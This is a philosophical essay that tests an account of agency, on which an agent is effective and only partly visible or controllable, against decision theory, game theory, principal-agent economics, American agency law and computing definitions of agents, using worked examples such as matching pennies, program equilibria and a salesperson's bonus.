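Suppose a walker is deciding whether to take an umbrella. A dry walk without one is worth 10, a wet walk is worth 0, and a walk carrying an umbrella is worth 6 in any weather. If the probability of rain is *p*, going without is worth 10 × (1 − *p*), so the walker leaves the umbrella at home when *p* is below 0.4 and takes it when *p* is above 0.4. Anyone who has these numbers can work out what the walker will do for every forecast.

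The theorist who invented the walker can see every step and change any of them by writing a different number. On the two-part account, the walker is therefore not an agent for the theorist. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses "agent" for any entity, usually a person, that can deliberate and act, and decision theorists keep using the word after they have written down the numbers.

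### Working back from choices

A theorist can also work out the numbers from what someone chooses. Representation theorems give the conditions for this. The best known is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory in 1944.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their method with three holidays. Suppose you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To find out how much better Bangkok is than Amsterdam, the theorist offers you a choice between Bangkok and a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjusts the odds until you don't mind which you get. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, and we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then Bangkok is worth

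1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4

The method works for every possible lottery if your preferences meet four conditions.

- *Completeness*: of any two options, you prefer one or are indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if you like C at least as much as B, and B at least as much as A, you like C at least as much as A.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
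- *Independence*: if you like B at least as much as A, you still do when each is only one prize in a lottery, as long as the odds and the other prize are the same.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that people who meet these conditions choose as if they were maximising expected utility, and that nobody else does.

Many people break the last condition. The economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices like these. The first is between $2,400 for certain and a lottery of 100 tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. The second is between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500. Many people take the certain money in the first and the 33% chance in the second. But the only difference between the two choices is that, in the second, the 66 tickets that paid $2,400 under either option pay nothing under either. No utility function produces both answers.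 A theorist could predict these people's choices perfectly, and they still would not be textbook agents, because the theory requires consistency, whether or not anything is hidden.

In many real decisions, nobody supplies the probabilities. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to recover them from choices too. If someone would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, and doesn't otherwise care how the coin lands, they must think heads more likely. Savage treated an act as a list that gives an outcome for every state of the world. If a person's preferences among all such lists met his conditions, he could derive from them a single set of probabilities and a utility function.

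Nobody will ever face most of these acts. With ten states and five outcomes, there are already 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million. Some are impossible to perform, such as the act that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. The theorist therefore needs to know what the agent would choose in situations that could never arise, which no real observer could see. This is the end of Demski's spectrum where there is no Vingean agency left.

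However, the theorist may know nothing about the mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, the probabilities and utilities derived from Savage's theorem need not be the person's real beliefs and desires. A different formula might better describe how the person decides. Someone might choose just as the umbrella calculation predicts but be following a rule of thumb learned from a parent.

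This ignorance doesn't help the two-part account much. The theorist ignores the mechanism because it makes no difference to the theorem. If a brain scan revealed the rule of thumb, the walker's choices would still meet Savage's conditions, and the theorist would still call the walker an agent.

The theorems also require less effectiveness than the account does. A mountaineer who is certain of sunshine and sets off into a storm can still meet all of Savage's conditions. The conditions do rule out one kind of self-defeat, because they require preferences to be transitive. Suppose someone will swap A for B and B for C, but prefers A to C strongly enough to pay $1 to swap back. After three trades, each of which they were happy to make, they have A again and are a dollar poorer.

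### An argument about legible strategies

Some people think that the textbook agent lacks whatever makes real agents interesting. On LessWrong, John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agency, proposed that an agent is something that chooses among its actions using a model of their consequences. In his example, an agent invests up to a dollar in the hope of a return. If the return stops depending on how much it invests, the agent will stop investing, whereas something that merely pays out a fixed sum will continue. This is close to the test that Kenton and colleagues apply to the mouse on the ice.

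A commenter objected that ideal game-theoretic agents are the opposite of what people on the forum call "agenty". The commenter argued that carrying out a strategy anyone can know is the trivial part, and that human agency matters when a situation is too complicated to analyse formally. Wentworth answered that decision theory and game theory are about how to achieve goals, and that it is mostly incidental whether the strategy is legible. He saw complexity as a constraint on real agents, not part of what makes them agents.

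Part of this disagreement was verbal, because people on the forum often use "agenty" for a feeling of being in control of one's own life. On the rest, Wentworth has the better case. The rook-ending program wins even if its opponent has memorised the printout, because the opponent's position is lost regardless of what they know. Calling its play the opposite of agency would mean that having a plan good enough to work even when published made the program less of an agent.

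Wentworth added that being legible or illegible is an advantage in some games, though he thought most game theorists don't study this. In such games, the two parts of the account aren't independent, because how much an opponent can see affects how effective a player is.

### Hiding a choice

In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin at the same moment. One player wins 1 from the other if the coins match, and loses 1 if they don't. If the opponent correctly predicts a player's choice with probability *q*, the player's average result per round is

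(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × (−1) = 1 − 2*q*

When *q* is 0.7, this is −0.4, a loss of about 40 over a hundred rounds. The player would do better if they were harder to predict.

The safe strategy is to toss the coin. The opponent's predictions are then right half the time, and the player's average result is 0. Showing each face equally often is not enough, because someone who strictly alternates heads and tails will lose every round once the opponent notices. If both players toss their coins, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Penalty kicks in football have much the same structure, since the goalkeeper wants to dive the way the kicker shoots. According to Wikipedia's *Matching pennies*, statistical analysis has found that kickers and goalkeepers choose roughly as the equilibrium requires.

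The coin-tosser can announce the strategy in advance without losing anything, as long as the result of each toss stays hidden until the opponent has chosen. The player therefore needs to hide the action but not the rule behind it. This fits poorly with the view that agency depends on a hidden mechanism.

The coin-tosser also resembles the heater that switches on and off at random. Tossing a coin can't win on average, even against a weak opponent. If the opponent shows heads 70% of the time, a player who notices can win 0.4 a round, but a coin-tosser still averages 0. The coin-tosser therefore achieves nothing compared with random play, but does 0.4 a round better than ordinary players whom the same opponent would predict 70% of the time. Tossing a coin is the most thoroughly hidden strategy, but it counts as effective only when compared with those predictable players.

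### Showing a program

Agents can also lose by hiding their rules. Suppose two people are deciding whether to let others use their spare disk space. Each gains if the other shares but would rather not share in return. They face a prisoner's dilemma, with the following payoffs to the person choosing the row.

| | Other shares | Other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 2 | 0 |
| Refuse | 3 | 1 |

Each player gets 1 more by refusing, whatever the other does. If they play once and can't see each other's reasoning, both refuse and each gets 1, although each would have got 2 if both had shared.

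The disk example comes from *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), which changes the game by having each person submit a computer program to make the choice. Each program can read the other's text. Tennenholtz's program compares the two texts, shares if they are identical and refuses otherwise.

If both people submit this program, both share and get 2. If one submits anything else, the other's program refuses to share, and the person who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching programs, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though they play only once. The programs can cooperate because each player's intentions are open to inspection. If a player could secretly replace the program after the comparison, the other would have no reason to trust it.

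Tennenholtz also proved that, in any game, programs of this kind can sustain every combination of strategies that gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold that player down to. In the disk game, that payoff is 1. The result covers unequal bargains. Suppose the agreed program always shares when the first player runs it, but shares only 60% of the time when the second does. The first player averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2, and the second averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. Both still do better than the 1 they would get by backing out. Transparency doesn't guarantee a bargain, since two programs that always refuse are also in equilibrium.

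Comparing texts is fragile in practice, because one extra space in either program would stop both from cooperating. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that doesn't need an exact copy. It cooperates immediately with a small probability, and otherwise runs the opponent's program to see how it would play against it, then copies that move. If that probability is 5%, two such programs will run each other about 20 times on average before one cooperates without running the other. Each earlier run then copies the move from the run it started, so both programs end up cooperating.

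In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) used programs that analyse each other's code instead of running it. Such a program searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. It can therefore cooperate with programs quite unlike itself, but never with one that defects against it.

These programs use access to the opponent's code in different ways. Tennenholtz's program checks whether the code matches its own, without analysing what it does. Oesterheld's runs the code to find out what the opponent will do, and those of Barasz and colleagues deduce this from the code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that programs which only run each other can't reach all the outcomes Tennenholtz's can, unless they share a source of random numbers.

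The two-part account can still count these programs as agents for each player, because neither player can alter what the other has submitted. This depends entirely on limited control, since the programs' workings are fully visible. The players do better in this game because of that visibility.

### Choosing in front of a predictor

Players who read each other's code can each adapt to the other, but in Newcomb's problem only one side can predict the other. Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969) introduced philosophers to this puzzle, devised by the physicist William Newcomb. A Being who has almost always predicted people's choices correctly presents you with two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if the Being predicted that you would take only the second box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both or decide at random. You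 choose after the Being has set up the boxes.

If the Being is right with probability *p*, taking only the second box is worth *p* × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both is worth

*p* × $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,001,000

The average payoffs are equal when the predictor's accuracy, *p*, is 0.5005, so taking one box looks better even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. At 99% accuracy, the averages are $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. But the money is already in the second box or it isn't, and in either case you get $1,000 more by taking both.

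In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 column in Scientific American, Gardner printed Nozick's analysis of the first 148 letters from readers who had tried to resolve the puzzle. Of these readers, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Another 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, five recommended cheating and four argued that no such predictor could exist.

Nozick favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. To support this, he imagined someone who doesn't know which of two men is their father. One man died young from an inherited disease, and the gene for it also makes people likely to become academics. It would be absurd to give up an academic career for baseball to avoid the disease, because the choice is only evidence about the gene and can't change it. Those who take one box have to explain why doing so to get the million is different.

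Both sides in this dispute treat the person at the boxes as an agent. They ask which choice is rational, and that question would make no sense about a falling stone. The Being can foresee the choice almost perfectly, but the account can reply that the Being still can't control it. Suppose, though, that the Being could foresee every step and also had the power to take over the person's hands but never used it. On this account, the person would no longer be an agent for the Being, although they would be making the same decision for the same reasons.

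Some people deny that Newcomb's problem involves a decision. Several of Gardner's readers held that people with free will couldn't be so predictable. *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* (Slezak 2005) reports that Richard Jeffrey, who developed a rival to Savage's theory, also came to think that Newcomb problems aren't decisions, and compared them to Escher's staircase. Jeffrey argued that people facing them have so much evidence linking their choices to what is in the boxes that they can't regard those choices as causes, and so can't see themselves as choosing freely.

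Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, replied that a person's beliefs about what they are about to do are closely tied to what makes them do it. By making up their mind, they create new evidence about their own action, which can outweigh the earlier correlations. If Joyce is right, the person still makes a decision even though the Being foresees it. Either way, Jeffrey's objection doesn't support the two-part account, because it depends on what the person choosing knows, not on what the Being can see.

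Philosophers also disagree about whether people can predict their own choices while making them. Liu and Price ask whether someone can think it 70% likely that they will do something while still deciding whether to do it. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi thought that deliberating people can't hold such probabilities, but Alan Hájek rejects their arguments in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016). If Spohn and Levi are right, every choice is hidden from the person making it, however much anyone else can see.

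The Being also has to keep its prediction secret. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes a machine that predicts people's actions with 99% accuracy. The machine works on Bob, a rebel who does the opposite of whatever anyone predicts, until the researchers show him its prediction. Like McCarthy's robots in the Game of Life, Bob could defy the prediction even if he followed a fixed rule that the machine knew completely.

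### The theorist and the player

Players benefit from making themselves harder to read in matching pennies and easier to read in the disk game. An employee may likewise gain when an employer can't see how hard they work. Being hard to read affects how well people play, but they would still be players without it. Someone whose opponent foresees every coin will lose every round, but will still have an aim and a choice to make in each one.

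A defender of the account can answer that the theorist isn't one of the players. The theorist can assume that both players have worked everything out, but a person playing chess has limited time and memory, and is surprised by the opponent's next move. Von Neumann proved that in chess either White can force a win, or Black can, or each can force at least a draw. Maschler, Solan and Zamir point out in *Game Theory* that nobody knows which of these is true. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, remarked in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that chess would lose most of its interest if anyone had a practical method for finding out.

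Matching pennies strengthens this answer. One player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ, so the two can't both predict each other perfectly and act on it. When players' interests are opposed like this, at least one of them must be unable to fully predict the other. A theorist can foresee both players' choices without contradiction only by staying out of the game and telling neither player what they foresee.

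An agent that knows too much about itself can also be unable to evaluate its options. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts the textbook agent, which acts on its environment from outside, with one that is part of the world it reasons about. Suppose such an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note. If it is certain that it will take the $5, it gives taking the $10 a probability of zero. The usual formula for what it would gain by taking the $10 divides by that probability, so it gives no answer.

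A program that reasons by proof can do worse. Suppose it takes the $10 unless it can prove the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If it found a proof, it would take the $5, making the first half of the statement true. The second half would also be true, because it assumes that the program takes the $10, and in logic anything follows from a false assumption. A proof would therefore make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, a statement is provable if one can prove that a proof of it would make it true. With enough time, the program therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

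These seem to be bad ways to reason about options one won't take, which is a simpler conclusion than that agents have to be partly hidden from themselves to choose well. People who are quite sure that they will take the $10 can easily say what they would get if they took the $5.

The defender's answer explains why an opponent's workings are usually hidden in practice, but not why decision theorists use "agent" as they do. They look at the game from outside and know each player's whole rule, but they still call the players agents. They also use the word for the walker with the umbrella, who has no opponent. Even inside the game, players who read each other's programs are still players, though nothing is hidden from them.

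Limited control fits games better. If Alice could choose Bob's moves as well as her own, a game theorist would write down one player instead of two. No player controls the deal of the cards either, but chance isn't a player with aims because it has no payoffs. A player therefore has outcomes to care about and moves that the other players can't make. This is close to half of the two-part account, although players don't have to be effective, since someone who loses every game still counts as one. The limit on control doesn't apply to the theorist, who can rewrite the walker's utilities at will and still calls the walker an agent.

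## Does the account fit economics and law, where an agent acts for someone else?

The players in matching pennies act for themselves, but economists and lawyers also use "agent" for someone who acts for another person, called the principal. An estate agent's principal is the person selling the house, and a lawyer's principal is the client.

The two-part account looks promising in economics, where the principal wants a result and often can't watch the person who is supposed to bring it about. The legal use looks like a counterexample, because a person is the principal's agent only if the principal has the right to control them.

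### What hidden effort costs

Ross gave economists an early definition in *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973), where one person is another's agent when the first acts for or represents the second in some range of decisions. Jensen and Meckling, in *Theory of the Firm* (1976), required a contract under which the principal delegates some decision-making authority to the agent. Neither definition refers to anything hidden.

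Hidden actions come in as the source of the trouble. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, writes the result of the work as

*x* = *x*(*a*, *θ*)

where *a* is the agent's effort and *θ* is luck. The principal sees only *x*, so a bad result could mean laziness or bad luck. As Harris and Raviv (1979) point out, the agent would rather work less, other things being equal, while the principal cares about effort only for what it brings in.

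Suppose an owner hires a salesperson to win an order worth 100. The chance of winning is 0.8 if the salesperson works hard and 0.4 if not, and a failed bid brings in nothing. The salesperson dislikes hard work and would need 10 to make up for it. They are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average pay, minus 10 if they work hard. They would earn nothing elsewhere, and their pay can't go below zero.

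If the owner can see effort, they pay 10 for hard work and nothing for anything less. The owner then keeps, on average,

0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70

If the owner can't see effort, paying 10 for it is useless, because the salesperson can take the money and coast. The owner can only offer a bonus, *b*, for winning the order. The salesperson works hard if

0.8*b* − 10 ≥ 0.4*b*

so the bonus must be at least 25. The owner pays it eight times in ten, which costs 20 on average and leaves 60. The salesperson gets 20 for work that costs them 10, so the owner's missing 10 has gone to them. It is still worth paying, since with no bonus the salesperson coasts and the owner averages 40.

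The owner's loss of 10 comes from hidden effort combined with the rule that pay can't be negative. Suppose the salesperson can instead put down a deposit of 10, which they lose if the bid fails, and gets 15 if it succeeds. Success still leaves them 25 better off than failure, so they still work hard, but their average pay is now 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 10 = 10. The owner gets 70 again, still without seeing the effort.

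Holmstrom gets a loss in another way, by assuming that the agent is risk-averse and so dislikes pay that depends on luck. In one of his examples, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine will run, on average, before it breaks down. If the owner can see the effort, the best contract is a fixed wage, and the machine runs for an average of 1 unit of time. If the owner sees only when the machine breaks down, the best contract pays more the longer it runs, and the average falls to ½. Holmstrom's measure of their joint welfare falls from 3/4 to 9/16. The owner could get more effort only by exposing the repairman to more risk, for which the repairman would want compensation.

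Jensen and Meckling divide the costs of delegation into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on reassuring the principal, and the "residual loss" from decisions that still aren't best for the principal. The loss of 30 when the owner offers no bonus is a residual loss. Their "monitoring" includes setting budget limits, pay policies and operating rules as well as watching the agent, so it combines seeing and controlling, which the two-part account treats separately.

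### Which evidence belongs in the contract

The owner may have other evidence about effort, such as a supervisor's report. Holmstrom proved that a signal is worth using in the contract if and only if it tells the principal something about effort that the result doesn't. A signal *y* adds nothing when

*f*(*x*, *y*, *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) × *h*(*x*, *a*)

where *f* is the probability of seeing result *x* and signal *y* when effort is *a*. Effort appears only in *h*, and *y* doesn't. Once the principal knows the result, learning the signal therefore leaves their estimate of effort where it was. In all other cases, a contract that uses the signal can make both people better off, provided that the signal costs nothing to collect.

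His proof is for a risk-averse agent, but the salesperson can illustrate the idea. Suppose the office log shows late working with probability 0.9 if the salesperson works hard and 0.3 if not, whether or not they win the order. The owner now pays the bonus only if the order comes in and the log shows late working. The chance of both is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 with hard work and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 without. The bonus must satisfy

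0.72*b* − 10 ≥ 0.12*b*

so 16.67 is enough. It costs the owner 12 on average and leaves 68. An unreliable log has recovered eight of the missing ten.

Making the bonus depend on a coin toss as well would recover nothing. If the owner paid only when the order came in and the coin landed heads, the bonus would have to double to 50 and would still cost 20 on average.

The result explains some familiar features of contracts. If the repairman's machine can fail because of a part he doesn't control, he should be paid more when that part caused the failure than when one of his own did. Farm workers paid a share of the crop shouldn't lose more from a natural disaster than their agreed share of the risk. An employer can save money by investigating only after bad results. But the theorem shows only whether a signal has some value. Holmstrom notes that the value may be negligible, and collecting the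 signal may cost more than it saves.

### Hidden, but not unpredictable

The owner who offers a bonus of 25 never sees the salesperson at work, but knows the salesperson will work hard because the owner can do the same calculation as the salesperson. Ross assumes that the principal knows exactly which action each possible fee will lead to. He says the principal doesn't just tell the agent what to do because it is difficult to check whether the agent has done it. Holmstrom concedes in a footnote that his principal can work out what a rational agent will do. The principal has to keep paying for results because the agent would otherwise stop making the effort.

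This is nearly the reverse of the drive to the airport. The visitor sees every turn but could not have predicted any of them, whereas the owner predicts the effort but never sees it. The two-part account covers both cases because either kind of ignorance counts as limited visibility, while Vingean agency covers only the drive. So the best-known economic theory of agents, which is about hidden action, does not in its basic form support the idea that agents are things whose actions we can't foresee.

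In a richer version of the model, Holmstrom considers an agent who learns something about the job after signing the contract but before choosing how hard to work. A repairman, for example, might open the machine and find an easy fault. The principal can still work out the rule the repairman will follow, but not how much effort he will make today. Ross thinks that for some questions the whole reason for having an agent is that the agent may know more than the principal. A principal who hires an agent for this reason is much more like Demski's Bob, who relies on Alice because she knows things he doesn't.

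Seeing the effort may not solve the principal's problem either. *Information Asymmetry, Accountability and Fiduciary Loyalty* (2017) borrows from economics the distinction between "non-observable" and "non-verifiable" information. The owner may know that the salesperson spent the week asleep, but if no court could confirm it, a promise to pay 10 for hard work is unenforceable. The owner can keep 70 only if effort is visible to whoever settles disputes, so the observer who matters may be a judge.

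### When the principal can see everything

In economics, a salesperson would still be an agent if the owner put a window in the office wall and could see their effort, so hidden effort can't be what makes them one. Holmstrom uses visible effort as his standard of comparison, and he calls the person doing the work "the agent" whether or not their effort is visible. Ross remarks that if the fee could depend directly on the act, the principal could force any act they liked and the theory would lose much of its interest. The agency *problem* would disappear under those conditions, but the person doing the work would still be an agent.

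A contract that forces the salesperson to work hard does so by making every other choice too expensive. The salesperson still decides, and could take the week off and lose the 10, so the owner's control is limited even when nothing is hidden. A defender of the account might argue that the owner has delegated no decision under such a contract, and that the salesperson therefore isn't an agent by Jensen and Meckling's definition, but this overlooks the choice the salesperson still has. The account can count the salesperson as an agent, but only by relying on limited control, as it had to in game theory.

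The requirement that an agent be effective fits economics and law less easily. A salesperson who coasts and wins four orders in ten is still the owner's agent, and so is one who wins none. Coasting may well be the salesperson's best choice by their own ordering of outcomes. An agent may be good at getting what they want and still serve the principal badly, so the account has to specify whose ordering it uses. If it uses the principal's, a disloyal agent hardly counts as an agent, yet economists developed principal-agent theory largely to deal with disloyal agents.

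Jensen and Meckling offer evidence that looks better for the account. They complain that economists had treated the firm as a "black box" that maximises profits, which is a fair description of something effective with hidden workings. Inside the firm they find contracts between people with conflicting aims, and they conclude that it is a mistake to think of a firm as a person with motives. On this view, the rival bakery looks like an agent only to people who can't see how it works. But their reason is that the firm's behaviour, like a market's, is the outcome of many people's conflicting aims. They model those people just as openly, as maximisers of their own utility, and still treat them as agents.

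### Agents who must obey

Unlike this account, American law requires an agent to be under someone else's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) is a summary of court-made law that judges often follow. Under section 1.01, an agent acts "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and both people must agree to this. According to Jackson's *Public and Private Fiduciaries*, even a right to veto the finished work is too little control to make someone an agent.

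Under Section 7.07, an agent is an employee if the principal has the right to control the "manner and means" of the work, even if the principal never uses it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law (Second) Agency* (1958) had referred to the worker's "physical conduct", which describes a farmhand's work better than an accountant's. Independent contractors, such as lawyers and brokers, can also be agents, but *From Fidelity to Precarity* (Westbrook, 2024) explains that their principals control only the results. The difference matters because an employer must pay for harm that employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work. If a restaurant can tell its delivery rider which streets to take and how to carry the food, an injured pedestrian can probably sue the restaurant as well as the rider.

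The boundary isn't clear. The Ninth Circuit's *4.4 Agent and Principal*, a definition for juries in federal courts in the western United States, requires control over the manner and means of every agent's work, not just an employee's. A jury that took it literally might decide that an independent broker isn't an agent.

But all these definitions require control, and courts treat it as essential. DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, describes *Hollingsworth v. Perry*, a Supreme Court case about a California ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage. State officials declined to defend the measure, so the people who had proposed it tried to defend it as agents of the state. The Court rejected this claim, partly because they "answer to no one" and decided for themselves what to argue. On the two-part account, that independence should have made them more like agents.

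Economists count some people as agents whom the law does not. Sitkoff (2013), in *The Fiduciary Obligations of Financial Advisors*, finds an agency problem wherever one person engages another to take "imperfectly observable discretionary actions" that affect the first person's wealth. "Imperfectly observable" means limited visibility and "discretionary" suggests limited control, so this is the closest either field comes to the two-part account, although the actions need only affect wealth, not succeed.

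| | Must they follow continuing instructions? | Agent in law? | Agency problem in economics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Yes, including on manner and means | Yes | Yes |
| Lawyer in private practice | Yes, mainly on results | Yes | Yes |
| Company director | No | No | Yes |
| Trustee | Usually not | Usually not | Yes |

The director and the trustee have the most freedom from the people they serve, so on this account they are the clearest agents in the table. Lawyers, however, do not count them as agents. Legal usage here resembles Milgram's, in which people are "agentic" when they act as instruments of someone else's wishes.

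### A right to control and the use of it

One reply is that having the right to control someone is different from controlling each step they take. A client can instruct a lawyer at any time but may not know how to draft a pleading. Jackson points out that agents often know more than their principals about the task and spend more time on it. Agents must also fill gaps in their instructions. Someone hired to mow a lawn may reasonably assume they can buy petrol for the mower, unless the owner tells them otherwise.

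Westbrook cites the judge Learned Hand, who held in 1917 that the purpose of delegating authority is to save people from constantly going back to the principal. Thomas Edison's company had authorised an employee to hire singers only on unusual payment terms. The employee promised one singer a more generous and customary deal, and Hand held the company to it.

This reply removes the direct contradiction, because a principal can have a full right of control and still see and control very little in practice. But the two ideas still conflict in some cases. Suppose a client sits beside a broker all day, watches every keystroke and approves each trade in advance. For that client, nothing about the trading is hidden or beyond control, so on the two-part account the broker is no longer an agent. In law the broker is still an agent, and the client's close supervision would be good evidence of it.

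The singer's case does show that an observer's ignorance can make a legal difference. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an agent can bind a principal if an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal has said or done, that the agent has permission. If the singer had known about the employee's private instructions, that belief would not have been reasonable and the generous contract would not have bound the company. The employee's power to bind the company therefore depended partly on what the singer knew. But the hidden fact was an instruction from the company, rather than anything about how the employee worked, and the employee would have been the company's agent whether or not the singer knew about it.

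### Why agents owe loyalty

A better reply starts from the duties the law imposes on agents. Under the American Law Institute's section 8.01, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit. Under section 8.06, a principal can consent to something that would otherwise be disloyal, but the agent must first disclose all the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's decision. These duties would have little point if principals could see and direct everything their agents did, as an operator directs a remote-controlled digger.

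Legal writers give much the same explanation. Westbrook reports that the duty of loyalty is strict partly because agents can easily hide misconduct and judges struggle to second-guess decisions left to the agent's discretion. DeMott, in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, describes front-running, in which a broker holding a client's order first trades for their own account. If the broker's trade is large enough to move the price, the client can end up with a worse deal and may never find out. Jackson adds that a duty to report to the principal reduces the agent's freedom but cannot eliminate it.

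DeMott discusses a case in which an Illinois court imposed a duty even before any agency existed. The court held that a commodities broker had to explain its fees to prospective clients, because the fees were complicated and the clients had no other way to learn about them.

That case also shows the limit of the reply. The broker owed the duty because its fees were obscure, although it wasn't yet the clients' agent. When a client watches every keystroke, the broker is an agent but nothing is obscure. DeMott explains that agents owe fiduciary duties as a category, whereas for some other relationships a court has to look at the facts of each one. The watched broker therefore owes full loyalty, even though the reason for the rule is hidden discretion and this broker has none.

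In law, as in the account, total control is incompatible with agency. A legal agent has to consent to the role and can give it up at any time, even if quitting breaks a contract. DeMott also says that agents must interpret their instructions according to what the principal would want now, which requires some judgement. So a principal never controls an agent as completely as an operator controls a digger. Whether a program could fill this role is a question about software. Desai (2026) opens an article on AI agents by setting the legal definition beside one from a computing textbook.

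Someone doesn't become your agent in law just because you can't control them. Suppose your neighbour mends your fence one night without asking. They do it well, you don't know how, and you could not have stopped them. By the two-part account, the neighbour is an agent for you as an observer, which seems right in the ordinary sense of the word. But they are not your agent in law, because you never asked them to act for you and they never agreed to take your instructions.

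## Does the account fit what computing calls an agent?

Programmers use "agent" for software that nobody has appointed to act for them in the legal sense. According to Timaite and Castelle, people often trace the word's use in AI to a 1958 paper by Oliver Selfridge, but few researchers focused on agents until the 1990s, when the Web was overwhelming its users with information and researchers proposed programs to sort through it for them.

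The broadest definition from that decade covers far more than such assistants. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which includes even a burglar alarm. The definition doesn't require that the agent's behaviour be effective, or that there be limits on how far its workings can be seen or controlled. The phrase "can be viewed as" implies an observer, but it doesn't limit what the observer knows.

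Russell and Norvig don't require an agent to succeed. They call an agent *rational* if it does the right thing to reach its goal, given the information it has, but an agent that does the wrong thing is still an agent, though a bad one. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser (1997) were stricter, requiring an agent to pursue its own agenda over time and to act in ways that affect what it senses later. A program that prints payslips from a monthly list would not qualify, because the payslips don't change next month's list.

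### Acting without intervention

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, report the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that "what is an agent?" is as embarrassing a question for researchers in their field as "what is intelligence?" is for AI researchers. Under the weaker of the two answers Wooldridge and Jennings give, an agent works without direct intervention, has some control over its actions and internal state, communicates with other agents, responds to changes around it and takes the initiative.

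They imagine a digital assistant whose user is editing a file when an email arrives saying that a conference has accepted the user's paper. The assistant shows the message at once, starts looking into travel without prompting, and soon presents the cheapest and most convenient options. The user could presumably cancel the search at any moment, but the assistant is still autonomous because the user doesn't intervene.

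The stronger answer, which comes from Dennett, is that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance. Wooldridge and Jennings agree with Shoham, who gave the example of the light switch, that people need such descriptions less as they learn more about a system. But they add that a complete technical description of a computer is hardly practical for explaining why a menu appears when someone clicks an icon. Describing a system's goals can help even an observer who knows how it works, as McCarthy argued about programs whose code is known.

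Among the definitions Timaite and Castelle survey, the closest to the two-part account is by the roboticist Tim Smithers. For Smithers, an autonomous agent copes with the consequences of its own actions while remaining able to carry out its tasks, which is a form of effectiveness. It also steers itself in a way that no observer can predict. But Smithers thought its behaviour was unpredictable because it keeps evolving, not because the observer lacks information. Such a robot would be unpredictable to everybody, including its designer.

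### Programs whose rules are out of sight

Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders made agency depend on how someone looks at a system. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they ask anyone who calls something an agent to first state a *level of abstraction*, which is a chosen set of observables, each with its possible values and a statement of what it stands for.

Observing only some features of an orderly system can make it look random. In *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test*, Floridi imagines watching chess while seeing only which column each piece is in. A rook moving up its column seems to stay still, and a bishop's move looks just like a rook's move sideways. Whether a move captures a piece seems random. Combining this view with one that shows only the rows recovers the whole game.

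At a given level, Floridi and Sanders call a system an agent if it has three properties.

- *Interactivity*: it changes state in response to a stimulus.
- *Autonomy*: it can change state without a stimulus.
- *Adaptability*: it can change the rules by which it changes state.

Floridi applies these three properties to a program that learns. A customer who can't see the program's code observes all three, so at the customer's level it is an agent. Someone who reads the code finds that the program only follows rules, so at that level it isn't adaptable and therefore isn't an agent.

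Suppose an email filter starts hiding a shop's newsletters after its user marks one as junk. The filter seems to the user to have changed its rules, but its programmer sees one fixed rule, which adds a point to every word in a message marked as junk and hides any message that scores more than ten. The device that kept reducing its own multiplier was ambiguous in the same way.

This seems to strongly support the two-part account, since hiding the rules turns a non-agent into an agent. However, people choose the level, and they can choose one that leaves out things they know. The filter's programmer can adopt the user's level and correctly call the filter an agent at that level. Under the two-part account, the programmer can't call it an agent, because they can follow and override every step.

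Something can also qualify as an agent only at a more detailed level of abstraction. In Floridi's example, a swinging pendulum seems autonomous but neither interactive nor adaptable if the observer ignores gravity and air resistance. Including air resistance makes it adaptable, and including the whistle it makes in the air makes it interactive, so it then counts as an agent. These three properties don't require effectiveness either. A filter that learned to hide every message its user wanted would still have all of them.

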